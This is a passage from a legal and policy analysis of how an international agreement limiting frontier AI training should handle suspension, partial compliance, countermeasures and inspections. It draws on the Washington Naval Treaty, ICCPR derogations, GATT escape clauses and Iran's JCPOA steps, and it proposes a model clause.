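The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest precedent in subject matter, since it limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Article XXII (HM Stationery Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924) allowed a party to suspend its obligations, but only "for the period of hostilities", if it was at war and judged that the war affected its naval defence. It first had to notify the other parties that the emergency required suspension. They would then consult on temporary changes to the treaty, and if they could not agree,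 any of them could suspend as well. After the war, all the parties would meet to consider modifications.

Two obligations continued even in wartime. A party could not turn a ship it had agreed to scrap back into a warship, and it could not seize warships its shipyards were building for another country, as Britain had done with two Turkish battleships in 1914. If circumstances changed short of war, Article XXI gave a party only the right to call a conference.

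None of the five powers seems to have invoked Article XXII, so there is no record of abuse. Japan objected to the ratios, which allowed it three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage, and a wartime suspension clause could not change them. It gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone two years later. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 improved on the clause by requiring the suspending party to specify which obligations it was suspending. Britain used the new clause as its drafters intended when it suspended that treaty after going to war in September 1939.

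Article 89 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation, is much looser. In war, the convention does not affect the "freedom of action" of the states concerned, whether they are fighting or neutral. The same applies to any state that "declares a state of national emergency and notifies the fact to the Council", the governing body of the International Civil Aviation Organization. The article does not require the state to give reasons, set a time limit or exempt any obligation from suspension.

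States have rarely relied on Article 89 formally, and some have closed their airspace on other grounds. In February 1971, India barred Pakistani aircraft from its airspace after hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore and blew it up. When Pakistan complained to the Council, India replied that the convention was no longer operating between the two countries. In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft and defended this as a countermeasure. Governments seem to have bypassed Article 89 more than they have abused it, even though invoking it requires little. One possible reason is that declaring a national emergency is embarrassing, so governments use another argument when they can find one.

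The Indian case also bears on who should judge a suspension. In 1972 the International Court of Justice held that a state cannot disable a treaty's dispute procedures merely by suspending the treaty unilaterally, because one purpose of those procedures may be to test whether the suspension is valid. An AI agreement should state this rule expressly. Otherwise a party could suspend the agreement and then claim that the body responsible for reviewing suspensions no longer had authority to do so.

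Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the most detailed of the three. It lets a government suspend certain rights, which is called derogation, in an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", and only to the extent "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". Some protections cannot be suspended, including the bans on torture and slavery. The government must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and notify them again when the suspension ends. The Human Rights Committee, the covenant's expert body, reviews derogations. Fellmeth (2023) notes that the committee regards Article 4 as a last resort, yet states have invoked it and its regional equivalents regularly.

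| Part | Washington Treaty, Article XXII | Chicago Convention, Article 89 | Civil and Political Rights Covenant, Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A war that affects the party's naval defence | War or a declared national emergency | A public emergency that threatens the life of the nation |
| Notice and reasons | Notice beforehand, stating that the emergency requires suspension | Notice of an emergency; none for war | Immediate notice with provisions and reasons, and another at the end |
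| Who judges | The party itself | The party itself, though others can bring a dispute to the Council | The party first, then the Human Rights Committee |
| Scope | Everything except two obligations | Everything | Only some rights, and only as far as necessary |
| Maximum length | The end of hostilities | None | No fixed limit |

### What governments did with the derogation clauses

Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, in *Emergency and Escape* (2011), counted 586 derogation notices that 33 states filed under the covenant and its European and American counterparts. Since a notice can stay in force for years, they also added up the years in which each state had a derogation in force, which came to 232 country-years.

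To find which governments could have used these clauses, they searched the US State Department's annual human rights reports for 1976 to 2007 for emergencies, declared or not. They found 1,193 country-years in which a party to at least one of the treaties was in an emergency. Governments derogated in only about 20 percent of these. In the other 80 percent, some governments restricted no rights and others restricted them without telling anyone, and the derogation data cannot separate the two.

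Stable democracies and countries whose courts could rule on executive decisions were more likely to derogate than other states. Each trait roughly doubled the odds in separate statistical models. Hafner-Burton and colleagues attribute this to domestic politics, since a government that answers to voters and judges gains time by announcing that its restrictions are lawful and temporary, while other governments have little need to do so.

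They also found that states that derogated once tended to keep doing so. Israel's derogation from the covenant had been in force continuously since 1991. Stable democracies with strong courts generally kept derogations short, except under extreme political violence, when five of them (Colombia, Israel, Turkey, Venezuela and Britain) derogated for five years or more. Peru filed 264 notices, more than any other state. Its constitution limited a state of emergency to 60 days but allowed renewal, so the government kept renewing. Any time limit in an AI agreement would have the same weakness if a party could renew its own suspension.

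The COVID-19 pandemic led to a surge in derogations, with 36 notices by 5 May 2020, according to ILA (2020), a report by a committee of the International Law Association. Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss argue in *Pandemic Pass* that these departed from the earlier pattern, in which democracies derogated most. They also warn that emergency restrictions meant to be temporary are often hard to roll back.

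This is useful evidence about how governments use a clause, but weaker evidence about whether the clause improves their behaviour, because Hafner-Burton and colleagues did not test whether derogating governments violated fewer rights than they otherwise would have. Their explanation also depends on voters and courts, and China's government faces neither competitive national elections nor courts that can overrule it. Neither China nor the United States is among the 33 states, and China has never ratified the covenant. In an AI agreement, the audience for a suspension notice would be mainly other governments.

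### The case for a clause

The argument for a clause runs through five premises. The first four concern what happens after signature.

Governments will sometimes stop complying with agreements they have signed, because prices move, technologies change, elections bring in new people, or a lobby that was weak at signing becomes strong. Rosendorff and Milner start from this in their work on trade. They think arms control has fewer of these shocks, because the public is less involved and the military, often the most important constituency, may take part in the negotiations. That would explain why arms control treaties lack suspension clauses. An AI agreement would probably be more like a trade agreement, because a ceiling on training would restrict very large companies with investors, customers and lobbyists, and any sudden technical advance would change what those companies stood to gain.

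In Rosendorff and Milner's model, two governments have agreed on low trade barriers and play the same game repeatedly. In each period, a government learns how strong its domestic pressure is, and so how much it would gain by raising barriers (B). It can comply, use the escape clause to raise barriers for one period and accept a visible penalty (k), or defect, which ends cooperation for good and loses it future benefits worth K. Escape is worth B − k and defection is worth B − K. If k is lower than K, the government therefore prefers escape to defection however large B is, and it complies whenever B is lower than k.

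Trade provides some evidence for this. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. Governments used it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the antidumping clause, which carried neither consequence, more than 2,000 times after 1970. They also pressured exporters into "voluntary" export limits, which the agreement did not provide for. In the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, governments banned these limits and removed the right to retaliate during the first three years of an escape. So when a clause is burdensome to use, governments look for easier routes, and a drafter has to close those routes as well as write the clause. New START's inspection exemption is the kind of route an AI agreement should close.

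Lawful suspension must also do less harm to the other parties than open violation. If the clause requires the suspending party to announce what it will stop doing, keep its other commitments, and return by a fixed date, the others can plan around the suspension. In the model, an open violation ends the agreement permanently. In an agreement like the MIRI draft, it could also lead to sabotage or military strikes.

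Drafters must then be able to make suspension burdensome enough to discourage casual use but less burdensome than violation. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger 2005) studies trade agreements in which only each government knows its own political pressures. An AI agreement would have the same difficulty, since a government can always claim that its emergency is grave. Attaching a burden to suspension helps because it also falls on governments that exaggerate.

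The last premise is that governments are more willing to sign an agreement they can suspend. Rosendorff and Milner argue that governments accept deeper commitments when they know they can escape them temporarily, and they cite scholars who think many countries would not have signed GATT without safeguards. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that parties to agreements like the MIRI draft become more likely to violate them if they are left too little sovereignty. He is discussing termination and withdrawal, but the reasoning also applies to suspension.

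If all five premises hold, an agreement with a suspension clause will attract more parties and lose fewer of them. The premise about harm is the most doubtful for AI.

### A worked example

Suppose that a state loses 5 if it suspends its obligations lawfully and 10 if it violates them openly. Occasionally, a shock means it would gain 3, 6 or 12 by not performing them. These numbers have no unit, and only their ranking matters.

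Without a clause, the state complies at 3 and at 6, because its losses from violating would exceed its gains. It violates at 12, for a net gain of 2.

With a suspension clause, the state still complies at 3. At 6 it suspends, because 6 − 5 leaves a gain of 1. At 12 it could violate for a gain of 2 or suspend for a gain of 7, so it suspends. The clause replaces the violation at 12 with an orderly suspension, but it also adds a suspension at 6, where the state would otherwise have complied.

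Whether the other parties gain from this trade depends on how much each act harms them and how often each shock occurs. If the shocks worth 6 and 12 are equally common, the clause replaces one violation with two suspensions, so the other parties gain only if a violation is more than twice as harmful as a suspension. If the shock worth 6 is four times as common as the shock worth 12, the clause replaces each violation with five suspensions, so a violation must be more than five times as harmful.

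The price also matters, and the drafters have some control over it.

| Cost of lawful suspension | Shock worth 3 | Shock worth 6 | Shock worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Suspends | Suspends | Suspends |
| 5 | Complies | Suspends | Suspends |
| 8 | Complies | Complies | Suspends |
| 11 | Complies | Complies | Violates |

At a price of 8, the other parties get the orderly suspension without the extra one. At 11, the clause goes unused. Drafters of a real agreement won't know these values, which will differ between states and change over time. A price set too low leads to too many suspensions, while one set too high leaves the clause unused and may lead to a violation. If a violation could be disastrous but a suspension under the clause could not, it is safer to set the price slightly too low.

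### Three objections

**A clause makes non-performance respectable.** There is good reason to worry that a clause would lower the penalty for not performing. Finke assumes that in an AI agreement without technical means of enforcement, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A clause that lets a government call its conduct lawful reduces the damage to its reputation. If everyone comes to see suspension as routine, the penalty in the example might fall from 5 to 2, and the state would then suspend at every shock. Peru's 60-day emergencies look something like this.

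But leaving out a suspension clause does not keep non-performance disreputable either. Russia called its suspensions lawful without one. A clause adds conditions that others can check. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Britain's highest court found the derogation invalid because it covered only foreigners, and the government gave up the detention power in 2005. The European Court of Human Rights later reached the same conclusion. Both courts could judge the derogation because the Convention's derogation clause gave them a standard to apply.

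The agreement can also make respectability depend on how a government behaves. If a suspension that lacks a valid ground or runs past its end date automatically counts as a violation, a government cannot keep the lawful label while ignoring the conditions. But I think the objection is partly right, which is a reason to attach real consequences to suspension rather than rely on disapproval alone.

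**A suspension that allows a prohibited AI training run is unsafe if one such run does irreversible harm.** Rosendorff and Milner's model is about tariffs. When a tariff comes down, trade largely recovers, so the other side can tolerate a bad year. A dangerous AI model does not disappear when its maker returns to compliance. A prohibited run during a suspension would do as much harm as a violation, so the clause would add dangerous runs without making anyone safer.

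This is a decisive argument against letting a party suspend the training ceiling, but it does not apply to every duty. A party that stops filing routine updates for a month while inspectors keep access to its data centres has not made a prohibited run possible. However, a state that shuts out every inspector can train in secret, which may have the same effect as suspending the ceiling. A clause therefore has to protect both the ceiling and enough monitoring to detect a large run.

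A single run just past the MIRI draft's ceiling would probably not be a catastrophe, since DeepSeek-R1 has already exceeded it. A run a hundred times larger than the ceiling would take a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips about twelve days. If a dangerous run needs at least that much compute, daily monitoring would give a little warning and monthly reports would give none. But better algorithms could make much smaller runs dangerous, and then even a short gap in monitoring would matter.

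Great powers sometimes ignore clauses. In April 1984 the United States announced that it no longer accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes with Central American states, effective immediately, even though its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction had promised six months' notice. Nicaragua sued three days later. The court held that the notice period applied, and the United States stopped taking part in the case.

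At other times states follow inconvenient clauses. The United States gave the required six months' notice before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. Japan gave two years' notice of ending the Washington Treaty and did not start building the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the permitted size, until the treaty had expired. But it had meanwhile cheated by building some cruisers heavier than it declared. Britain, France and Russia have all filed derogations from human rights treaties.

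These examples suggest that great powers will often follow the procedure for leaving an obligation, especially when waiting does them little harm, but will skip it when something they care about is at stake. This is a serious limit, because a suspension clause will not hold back a government that has decided to build superintelligence. It may still affect a government that is divided, under pressure from an industry, or worried about its allies, and those cases are probably more common.

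A suspension clause is also useful when a state ignores it. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the international institution tells other governments whether a state that used the escape clause has borne the penalty, but does not enforce it. If an AI agreement offers a lawful way to suspend and a state shuts out inspectors without using it, the other states learn something about its intentions earlier than they would under a treaty with no clause.

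A more troubling version of this objection is that clauses bind only the parties that take law seriously. Hafner-Burton and colleagues found that states with weak courts seldom derogated, and gave less information when they did. They cite Eric Neumayer's *Do Governments Mean Business When They Derogate*, which studies violations during notified emergencies, as showing that autocracies increase violations of most covenant rights in an emergency. If one great power in an AI agreement honoured the limits on suspension and the other did not, the one that complied would be worse off. No wording of the suspension clause can solve this, so the agreement has to rely on verification and on what the other parties are allowed to do in response.

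### A model clause

An express clause is better than silence or a ban, provided that it is narrow and that suspension costs something. A short version for an agreement like the MIRI draft could read:

1. A party may suspend an obligation listed in Annex A, and no other, as far as is strictly necessary because of another party's serious violation of this agreement, or armed conflict or a public emergency on its own territory.
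2. It must give all parties 14 days' written notice, stating the obligation, the ground, its evidence and an end date. After an armed attack on its territory, it may suspend at once and must give notice within 24 hours.
3. A standing panel of three independent experts must report within 14 days of the notice on whether the ground exists. If a majority finds that it does not, the party must perform.
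4. No suspension may last more than 90 days. The panel may approve one extension of up to 90 days on the same ground.
5. During a suspension, the party has no vote in the Executive Council and may not begin a training run that requires approval.
6. A suspension that does not comply with this article is a violation. Suspending any part of this agreement does not affect the panel's authority. No party may suspend this agreement on any other legal basis.

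The annex lists the obligations a party may suspend, so any that the drafters forget to list stay in force. The training ceiling would not be listed. The phrase "strictly necessary" follows the covenant and lets the panel object when a party has a real emergency but suspends more than the emergency requires. There are deliberately only two grounds for suspension, and how the panel should test them needs separate treatment.

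Fourteen days' notice is much shorter than the Vienna Convention's three months. It matches the notice that the MIRI draft requires before a party moves AI chips, and inspectors could use the time to record where a party's chips are and what they are being used for. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on how fast a state outside the agreement could build a large data centre. A suspending party would already have its data centres, so a longer notice period would mostly prolong the dispute. The agreement makes an exception for armed attack because no government would wait two weeks to suspend after being attacked.

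The panel exists because the Executive Council decides by consensus, which would let a suspending great power veto the judgment on its own conduct. The parties would appoint the experts when the agreement enters into force, before anyone knows whose suspension they will judge. Governments will dislike this paragraph, and the United States and China may insist on judging their own grounds, as the naval powers did in 1922. If they do, the other paragraphs matter more, especially those setting the price and the time limit.

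The limit of 90 days with a single extension is a response to the case of Peru. A party cannot renew its own suspension, and after at most 180 days it must perform its obligations or be in violation. The length is a guess, and a shorter limit might be better if AI development speeds up.

Under the fifth paragraph, a government that wants to suspend in order to gain ground in AI would first have to stop its own larger lawful training runs. This would most burden the states with the biggest AI industries, which also have the most to gain from escaping the agreement. A state at war might not care much about those runs, and the requirement would then do little to deter it.

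The last paragraph would rule out easier ways to stop complying. It would also stop a party from suspending the training ceiling under the Vienna Convention in response to a rival's breach. The Convention allows this restriction because it lets treaties set their own rules for breach. Governments are most likely to reject this provision, because a party that caught a rival training past the ceiling could not lawfully do the same unless it withdrew. The alternative is a clause under which one violation of the ceiling could lawfully release every other party from it.

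## Partial compliance: which duties may be paused and how others may respond

Governments seldom stop performing an agreement all at once. Russia suspended New START but promised to keep its numerical limits. A government in a dispute usually wants to put pressure on the other side without losing what the agreement gives it, such as a view inside its rival's data centres. It may also hope that other parties will tolerate a small lapse. A drafter therefore has to decide, for each duty, whether a party may pause it (in the model clause, by filling in Annex A) and how the others may respond.

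### Sorting an AI agreement's duties

Pausing a duty does limited harm if the other parties can later find out what happened and correct it. If a state submits its chip register three weeks late, inspectors can still count the chips. Pausing limits on training does not meet this condition, because nobody can undo a training run.

How long the other parties can go without inspections depends on the size of the site. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in 1.2 days, one of 1,000 in just under 12 days, and one of 100 in about 117 days. Their ceiling for further training of an existing model is ten times lower, which cuts these times to about three hours, 28 hours and 12 days. If a pause has to end before a site could finish a prohibited run, the other parties could accept about a week without inspectors at a site with 100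 H100-equivalents and a day at a site with 1,000, but almost no gap at much larger sites. A state might also close hundreds of small sites to inspectors at once and split one run between them, so the agreement would need to cap the total capacity that inspectors cannot see.

The safe length of a pause may shrink over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued despite the draft's restrictions on research, a safe limit of seven days would fall to little more than two days after a year.

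Updates to the chip register are easier to pause. They are due every 90 days, and the other parties could tolerate one missed update as long as inspectors can still visit the sites. Reports on training runs are different because they are a condition of permission to train. A party could stop reporting for months without harming anyone if it also stopped the runs it would have had to report, and the model clause already bars a suspending party from starting them.

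A party may stop moving chips, but it should not be able to move them without notice. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Chips that leave a declared site without notice may therefore never be found. Even a state under attack would not need to move chips without notifying the others, because the draft lets a party make an emergency transfer and notify them as soon as practicable.

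A party can stop attending meetings for the full 90 days allowed by the model clause if its absence cannot block decisions. While the Soviet Union boycotted the UN Security Council from January to August 1950, the Council voted to help defend South Korea. It could do so because it did not treat an absence as a veto. Under the model clause, a suspending party loses its vote, so its absence cannot block decisions either.

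Parties should never be allowed to suspend their duty of confidentiality. Inspectors who approve training runs can see all the code and data, and whistleblowers depend on the agreement to keep their names secret. No party would open its files if others could release them after a later dispute. Keeping this information secret also places little burden on a suspending party.

| Duty | What the others could lose during a pause | Longest pause they could tolerate |
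|---|---|---|
| Training limits | Their safety from a prohibited model, for good | None |
| Chip register | An up-to-date count, which inspectors can redo | One missed update, up to 90 days |
| Reports on training runs | Warning of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | 90 days, if the party starts no such runs |
| Inspections | Knowledge of what the chips are doing | About a week at 100 H100-equivalents, a day at 1,000, almost none above that |
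| Notice of chip transfers | Knowledge of where the chips are | None, though a party may stop moving chips |
| Meetings | A place to settle the dispute | 90 days, if absence blocks nothing |
| Confidentiality | Secrets, for good | None |

### What the law lets a party split off

The agreement has to list the duties that may be paused, because Article 44 of the Vienna Convention makes suspension all-or-nothing by default, even when a party uses a treaty's own right to suspend. An AI agreement that said only "a party may suspend this agreement" would allow only complete suspension, which is the most dangerous kind.

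Article 44 has an exception for a party that relies on one of the Convention's own grounds, such as a fundamental change of circumstances. If the ground concerns only certain clauses, the party may suspend those clauses alone, provided that:

- the treaty can operate without them;
- the other parties' acceptance of them was not an essential basis of their consent to the treaty;
- it would not be unjust to go on performing the rest.

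A state with a complaint about transfer paperwork might meet these conditions, but one that wanted to end inspections and keep everything else would fail the consent condition, because the parties recognise in the MIRI draft's preamble that the agreement's stability relies on verification.

Article 44 of the Vienna Convention does not restrict a party responding to a material breach, so that party may choose how much of the treaty to suspend. This choice matters most under Article 60(2)(c), which covers treaties in which one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party", because it lets an innocent party suspend the treaty towards all other parties.

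### Is a training limit that kind of obligation?

The idea behind Article 60(2)(c) comes largely from Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British lawyer who worked on the law of treaties for the International Law Commission in the 1950s. He separated ordinary reciprocal obligations, which states exchange with one another, from two other types. Each state performs interdependent obligations, such as disarmament, because all the others do. Integral obligations, such as the ban on genocide, bind a state whatever other states do.

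A training limit looks interdependent because a state cannot suspend it towards one country only. A government can raise tariffs on Chinese goods alone, but if the United States trained past the ceiling in reply to a Chinese violation, Brazil would face the resulting model too. A right to suspend the limit between two states would be meaningless, so the law has to release a party from it towards all the other parties or none of them.

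A government looking for a way out could cite a run only slightly past 10^24 FLOP, a level that DeepSeek-R1 has already passed. The objection that such a run would not radically change any party's position is weaker than it seems, because the test in Article 60 concerns the character of the treaty, and the Convention defines a material breach by the importance of the provision rather than the size of the violation. Some lawyers, however, think that only a significant violation counts.

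A more serious objection depends on what makes advanced AI dangerous. If the danger is that a rival gains a decisive advantage, the limit is interdependent, and a state whose rival cheats has an obvious reason to catch up. But if the danger is that nobody can control a superintelligence, a rival's violation gives no reason to copy it, because a second training run only adds a second chance of disaster. Scher and colleagues take this view and call a race to superintelligence "lose-lose". On their premises, the limit is more like the ban on genocide, which states must obey even when others break it.

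Governments would probably hold some mixture of these views, and a court would be unlikely to call the training limit integral. The Convention protects some provisions from suspension after a breach, but only those that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character, and a limit on computation is very different from the rules on prisoners of war. The default law would therefore very likely treat a training limit as interdependent, and one state's violation could release every other party from it. Drafters who accept the argument about uncontrollable AI have to override that default in the text, as the last paragraph of the model clause does.

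### Iran's steps away from the nuclear deal, 2019 to 2020

The best-documented case of suspending an agreement piece by piece is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme and accept close monitoring in return for the lifting of sanctions. The Vienna Convention did not govern the agreement because it was a political commitment, not a treaty. The agreement's text is annexed to UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015).

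The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and brought back its sanctions, even though international inspectors had verified that Iran was complying. On 8 May 2019, Iran announced that it would reduce its own commitments every 60 days unless the remaining parties made up for the sanctions, according to Erästö's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Iran relied on paragraph 26 of the deal, which recorded that it would treat new nuclear sanctions as grounds to stop performing "in whole or in part". It also relied on paragraph 36, which let a party do the same if its complaint of "significant non-performance" remained unresolved after a set procedure.

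Iran's first four reductions appear here with the measurements that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported at the time, when its inspectors were still in the country. The fifth reduction was an announcement.

| Announced | Limit Iran dropped | What followed | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride (202.8 kg of uranium) and 130 tonnes of heavy water | 205 kg of uranium by 1 July and 372.3 kg in November; 131.5 tonnes of heavy water in November | Diluting the excess or shipping it abroad |
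| July 2019 | Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent | Enrichment to about 4.5 percent | Returning to the lower level and removing the richer uranium |
| September 2019 | Limits on research with advanced centrifuges | Advanced machines installed, some accumulating enriched uranium | Dismantling the machines and storing them under seal, though the knowledge would remain |
| November 2019 | No enrichment at the underground Fordow plant | Enrichment under way at Fordow | Stopping, and removing the material |
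| January 2020 | About 5,060 operating centrifuges at the Natanz plant | No new number announced | Returning extra machines to storage |

Iran started small. Its stockpile of enriched uranium was about 1 percent over the limit in July and 84 percent over in November. In September, Iran activated 20 centrifuges of each of two advanced models, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Iran had enriched uranium to 4.5 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent needed for weapons.

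Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, wrote on 5 January 2020 that "all 5 steps are reversible" if the other side met its obligations, in a post quoted by the United States Institute of Peace's Iran Primer. This was mostly true of the uranium, but the centrifuge work was harder to reverse because Iran's engineers learned from it. The Arms Control Association (2022) judged that this knowledge might slightly shorten the twelve months that Iran would need, under the deal's full limits, to make enough material for a bomb. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) were more worried, saying in January 2020 that Iran's actions had "increasingly severe and non-reversible" implications (Curtis and Lincy 2020, *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism*).

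The United States also made it harder for Iran to comply. In May 2019 it withdrew the waivers that had let Iran ship surplus uranium and heavy water abroad, which was how Iran had stayed under its limits on both. The UN Secretary-General described the decision as contrary to Resolution 2231.

Whether Iran followed the deal's rules is disputed. The E3 said that Iran had never used the formal procedure, and Iran replied that it had, through letters from its president and a year of ministers' meetings. Curtis and Lincy think the text favours the E3, since paragraph 36 requires a party to try the procedure before it stops performing. But paragraph 26 mentions no procedure, and it covers exactly what the United States had done. An AI agreement should have a single route to suspension, so that a party cannot choose whichever route has fewer conditions.

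Iran's gradual steps kept the other parties in the deal for a while. The E3 waited until 14 January 2020 to begin the dispute procedure, and the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, then said he would keep extending it to preserve the deal. Russia and China blamed Washington and pointed out that Iran still admitted inspectors. If Iran had dropped every limit in May 2019, the Europeans would probably have restored sanctions that year.

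But this patience also eroded the limits the deal existed to impose, since no single step seemed worth ending the deal over. After eight months Iran accepted no limit on the level, quantity or speed of its enrichment. It had not got what it wanted either, because the European trade channel meant to soften the sanctions did not operate in 2019 and covered only goods such as food and medicine. By January 2021 Iran was enriching to 20 percent at Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association, and it cut back the IAEA's monitoring the next month. The E3 restored the UN sanctions in September 2025, three months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The steps did preserve the deal's procedures and some room for negotiation. The American withdrawal prompted Iran's steps, and it is hard to say how much a better text would have changed.

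Part of the trouble was that the E3 had few possible responses. They could protest or send the dispute to the Security Council, where all earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Negotiators had designed this "snapback" so that Russia and China could not shield Iran, but it was so severe that for years the E3 preferred to do almost nothing.

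### How far a response may go

The law of countermeasures requires a response to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. In the Danube dams case, Hungary abandoned its share of a joint project, and Czechoslovakia built a replacement on its own territory and in October 1992 diverted most of the river into it. The International Court of Justice held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river, but it did not object to Czechoslovakia having built the works.

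A state whose rival has broken an AI agreement could prepare a response without yet carrying it out. The International Law Commission's rules say that countermeasures should, as far as possible, allow the parties to resume performance afterwards. A training run above the agreement's ceiling does not meet this requirement, because a state can delete its copy of the model but cannot easily prove that no other copy exists.

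Trade law sets a more exact limit. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, the value of a wronged member's retaliation must equal the trade it has lost, and arbitrators settle disputes over the amount. In 1999 the United States asked to retaliate against $520 million a year of European trade over the EU's banana import rules, and the arbitrators allowed $191.4 million. The losing member cannot veto retaliation, because the WTO authorises it unless every member objects.

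This way of deciding would suit an AI agreement better than the MIRI draft's consensus rule, which lets an accused member of the Executive Council block a decision against itself. Equal value is harder to apply, because nobody knows how much a month without inspections harms the other parties. Counting chips would be a rough substitute. If a state shuts inspectors out of a site with 5,000 H100-equivalents, the others could hold back up to 5,000 H100-equivalents of chip sales until it lets them in again.

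Equal penalties also work less well against secret cheating. Tariffs are public, so a country that breaks trade rules can expect to be caught. If a government thinks it has only an even chance of being caught hiding a training run, a penalty equal to its gain would on average take back half of that gain, and only a penalty at least twice the gain would deter it. Responses to an open suspension should therefore match the harm, and responses to a concealed one should exceed it. This would also give governments a reason to announce a suspension.

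| What a party does | What the others may do | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a register update or a meeting | Require an explanation within five days; send inspectors to count its chips; decide without it | Hold back their own registers |
| Suspends a listed duty without notice, or past the end date | Refuse to approve its training runs above 10^22 FLOP; stop sharing their own reports with it, while still sending them to the technical body | Refuse its inspectors |
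| Shuts inspectors out where the agreement requires them, or moves chips without notice | Hold back chip sales, up to the number of chips out of sight; block its purchases of chipmaking equipment; require it to switch the chips off | Refuse its inspectors |
| Hides chips or a training run, or passes the ceiling | All of the above at several times the amount hidden; sanctions; a demand that it surrender hardware | Train past the ceiling themselves |

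Each response would begin once the model clause's three-expert panel had confirmed the facts, unless every member of the Executive Council objected, and would end when the party resumed performance. The agreement should also bar all other countermeasures. The model clause bars suspension on other legal grounds, but countermeasures are legally distinct and would otherwise remain available. Parties could still take the MIRI draft's protective actions, including military strikes, on evidence of a superintelligence project.

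### When a state keeps the limit but ends inspections

Suppose China announces that it will respect the 10^24 FLOP ceiling but will admit no more foreign inspectors. Russia made a similar promise about warheads, but China could break this one within hours at a site with 100,000 H100 chips. Satellites can detect the heat and power supply of a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

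The other parties could probably treat this as a material breach. The International Law Commission noted in 1966 that a provision can be essential even if it is secondary to a treaty's main purpose, because it may have persuaded the others to sign. Under the Vienna Convention's default rules, all the other parties might then be free to train. The model clause would not allow that, but it would make closing a large site a violation from the first day.

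Washington's most obvious reply would be to expel China's inspectors. That would be a response in kind, similar to what the United States did in 2023 when it stopped sending Russia data on US nuclear forces. But then neither government could see what the other was doing, and the other parties would be unsure about both. Withholding chips would hurt China without leaving anyone less informed, though it would hurt less as China makes more of its own.

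The agreement could also let China keep inspectors out without alarming anyone if it switched off the chips, as the MIRI draft requires when the technical body cannot verify their use. A site with 100,000 H100s, at about 700 watts each, draws some 70 megawatts before cooling, so other countries could see from space that it had cooled down. The shutdown would have to be complete, because a tenth of those chips could reach the ceiling in little more than a day. China would lose whatever services the site had been running, which would give it a reason to readmit inspectors. A government at war is unlikely to switch off a data centre that its army uses, and the other countries would then have only the responses in the table.

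### When a state recalls its inspectors

The MIRI draft requires inspectors from both founders to approve larger runs on site, which creates an awkward version of the same problem. If China recalls its inspectors from the United States in a dispute over chip exports, may an American company start a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the ceiling?

As the draft stands, the United States may not proceed without approval from China's inspectors, even if China has brought them home. Washington could argue that China had made approval impossible and so could not complain of its absence. It could cite a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, in a dispute between Germany and Poland over a factory at Chorzów. The court held that a state cannot rely on another's failure to perform if its own illegal act caused the failure.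 But China's withdrawal of its inspectors would be hard to call illegal, because the draft does not expressly require either country to station inspectors abroad. The draft also lets either country's inspectors refuse approval without giving a reason, so withdrawing them would have the same effect as a refusal it already permits.

Calling the run a countermeasure would not help much. A countermeasure also requires an earlier wrong by another state, and it excuses a breach only towards that state. The United States owes compliance with the approval rule to all the parties, so France or India could still object. The company would also risk sabotage by another government, which could treat a fairly ordinary but unauthorised run as a reason to act.

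China, meanwhile, could go on training, since its own inspectors would be at home and the American ones would still be at Chinese sites. Washington could respond by having its inspectors refuse Chinese runs. That would be lawful under the draft and equal in kind, and the Americans could still observe China's data centres, but it would freeze runs of this size everywhere. Someone mainly worried about superintelligence might not mind, but a rule that lets either great power halt other countries' research by recalling a few officials will make the agreement unpopular with the countries it most needs to keep.

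A better rule would have the technical body appoint a substitute from a third country if a country leaves the post vacant for 14 days. The substitute's written approval would count in place of the missing one. Both founders would approve the list of possible substitutes in advance, much as the draft has the technical body keep lists of approved inspectors for challenge inspections. China would still receive the reports on each run and could send its own people back at any time. The rule would apply only if the United States had issued visas and opened the site. Otherwise, a host could create the vacancy itself and then fill it with someone more agreeable. The American company could then lawfully start its run after about two weeks, if the substitute approved it.

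## Keeping compute reporting and inspections running during a dispute

Almost every suspension a party could safely make depends on inspectors staying, because they would recount its chips and notice any unreported training run. This suggests that the agreement should not allow parties to suspend monitoring, so that whatever else a party suspends, the others can still tell what its chips are doing.

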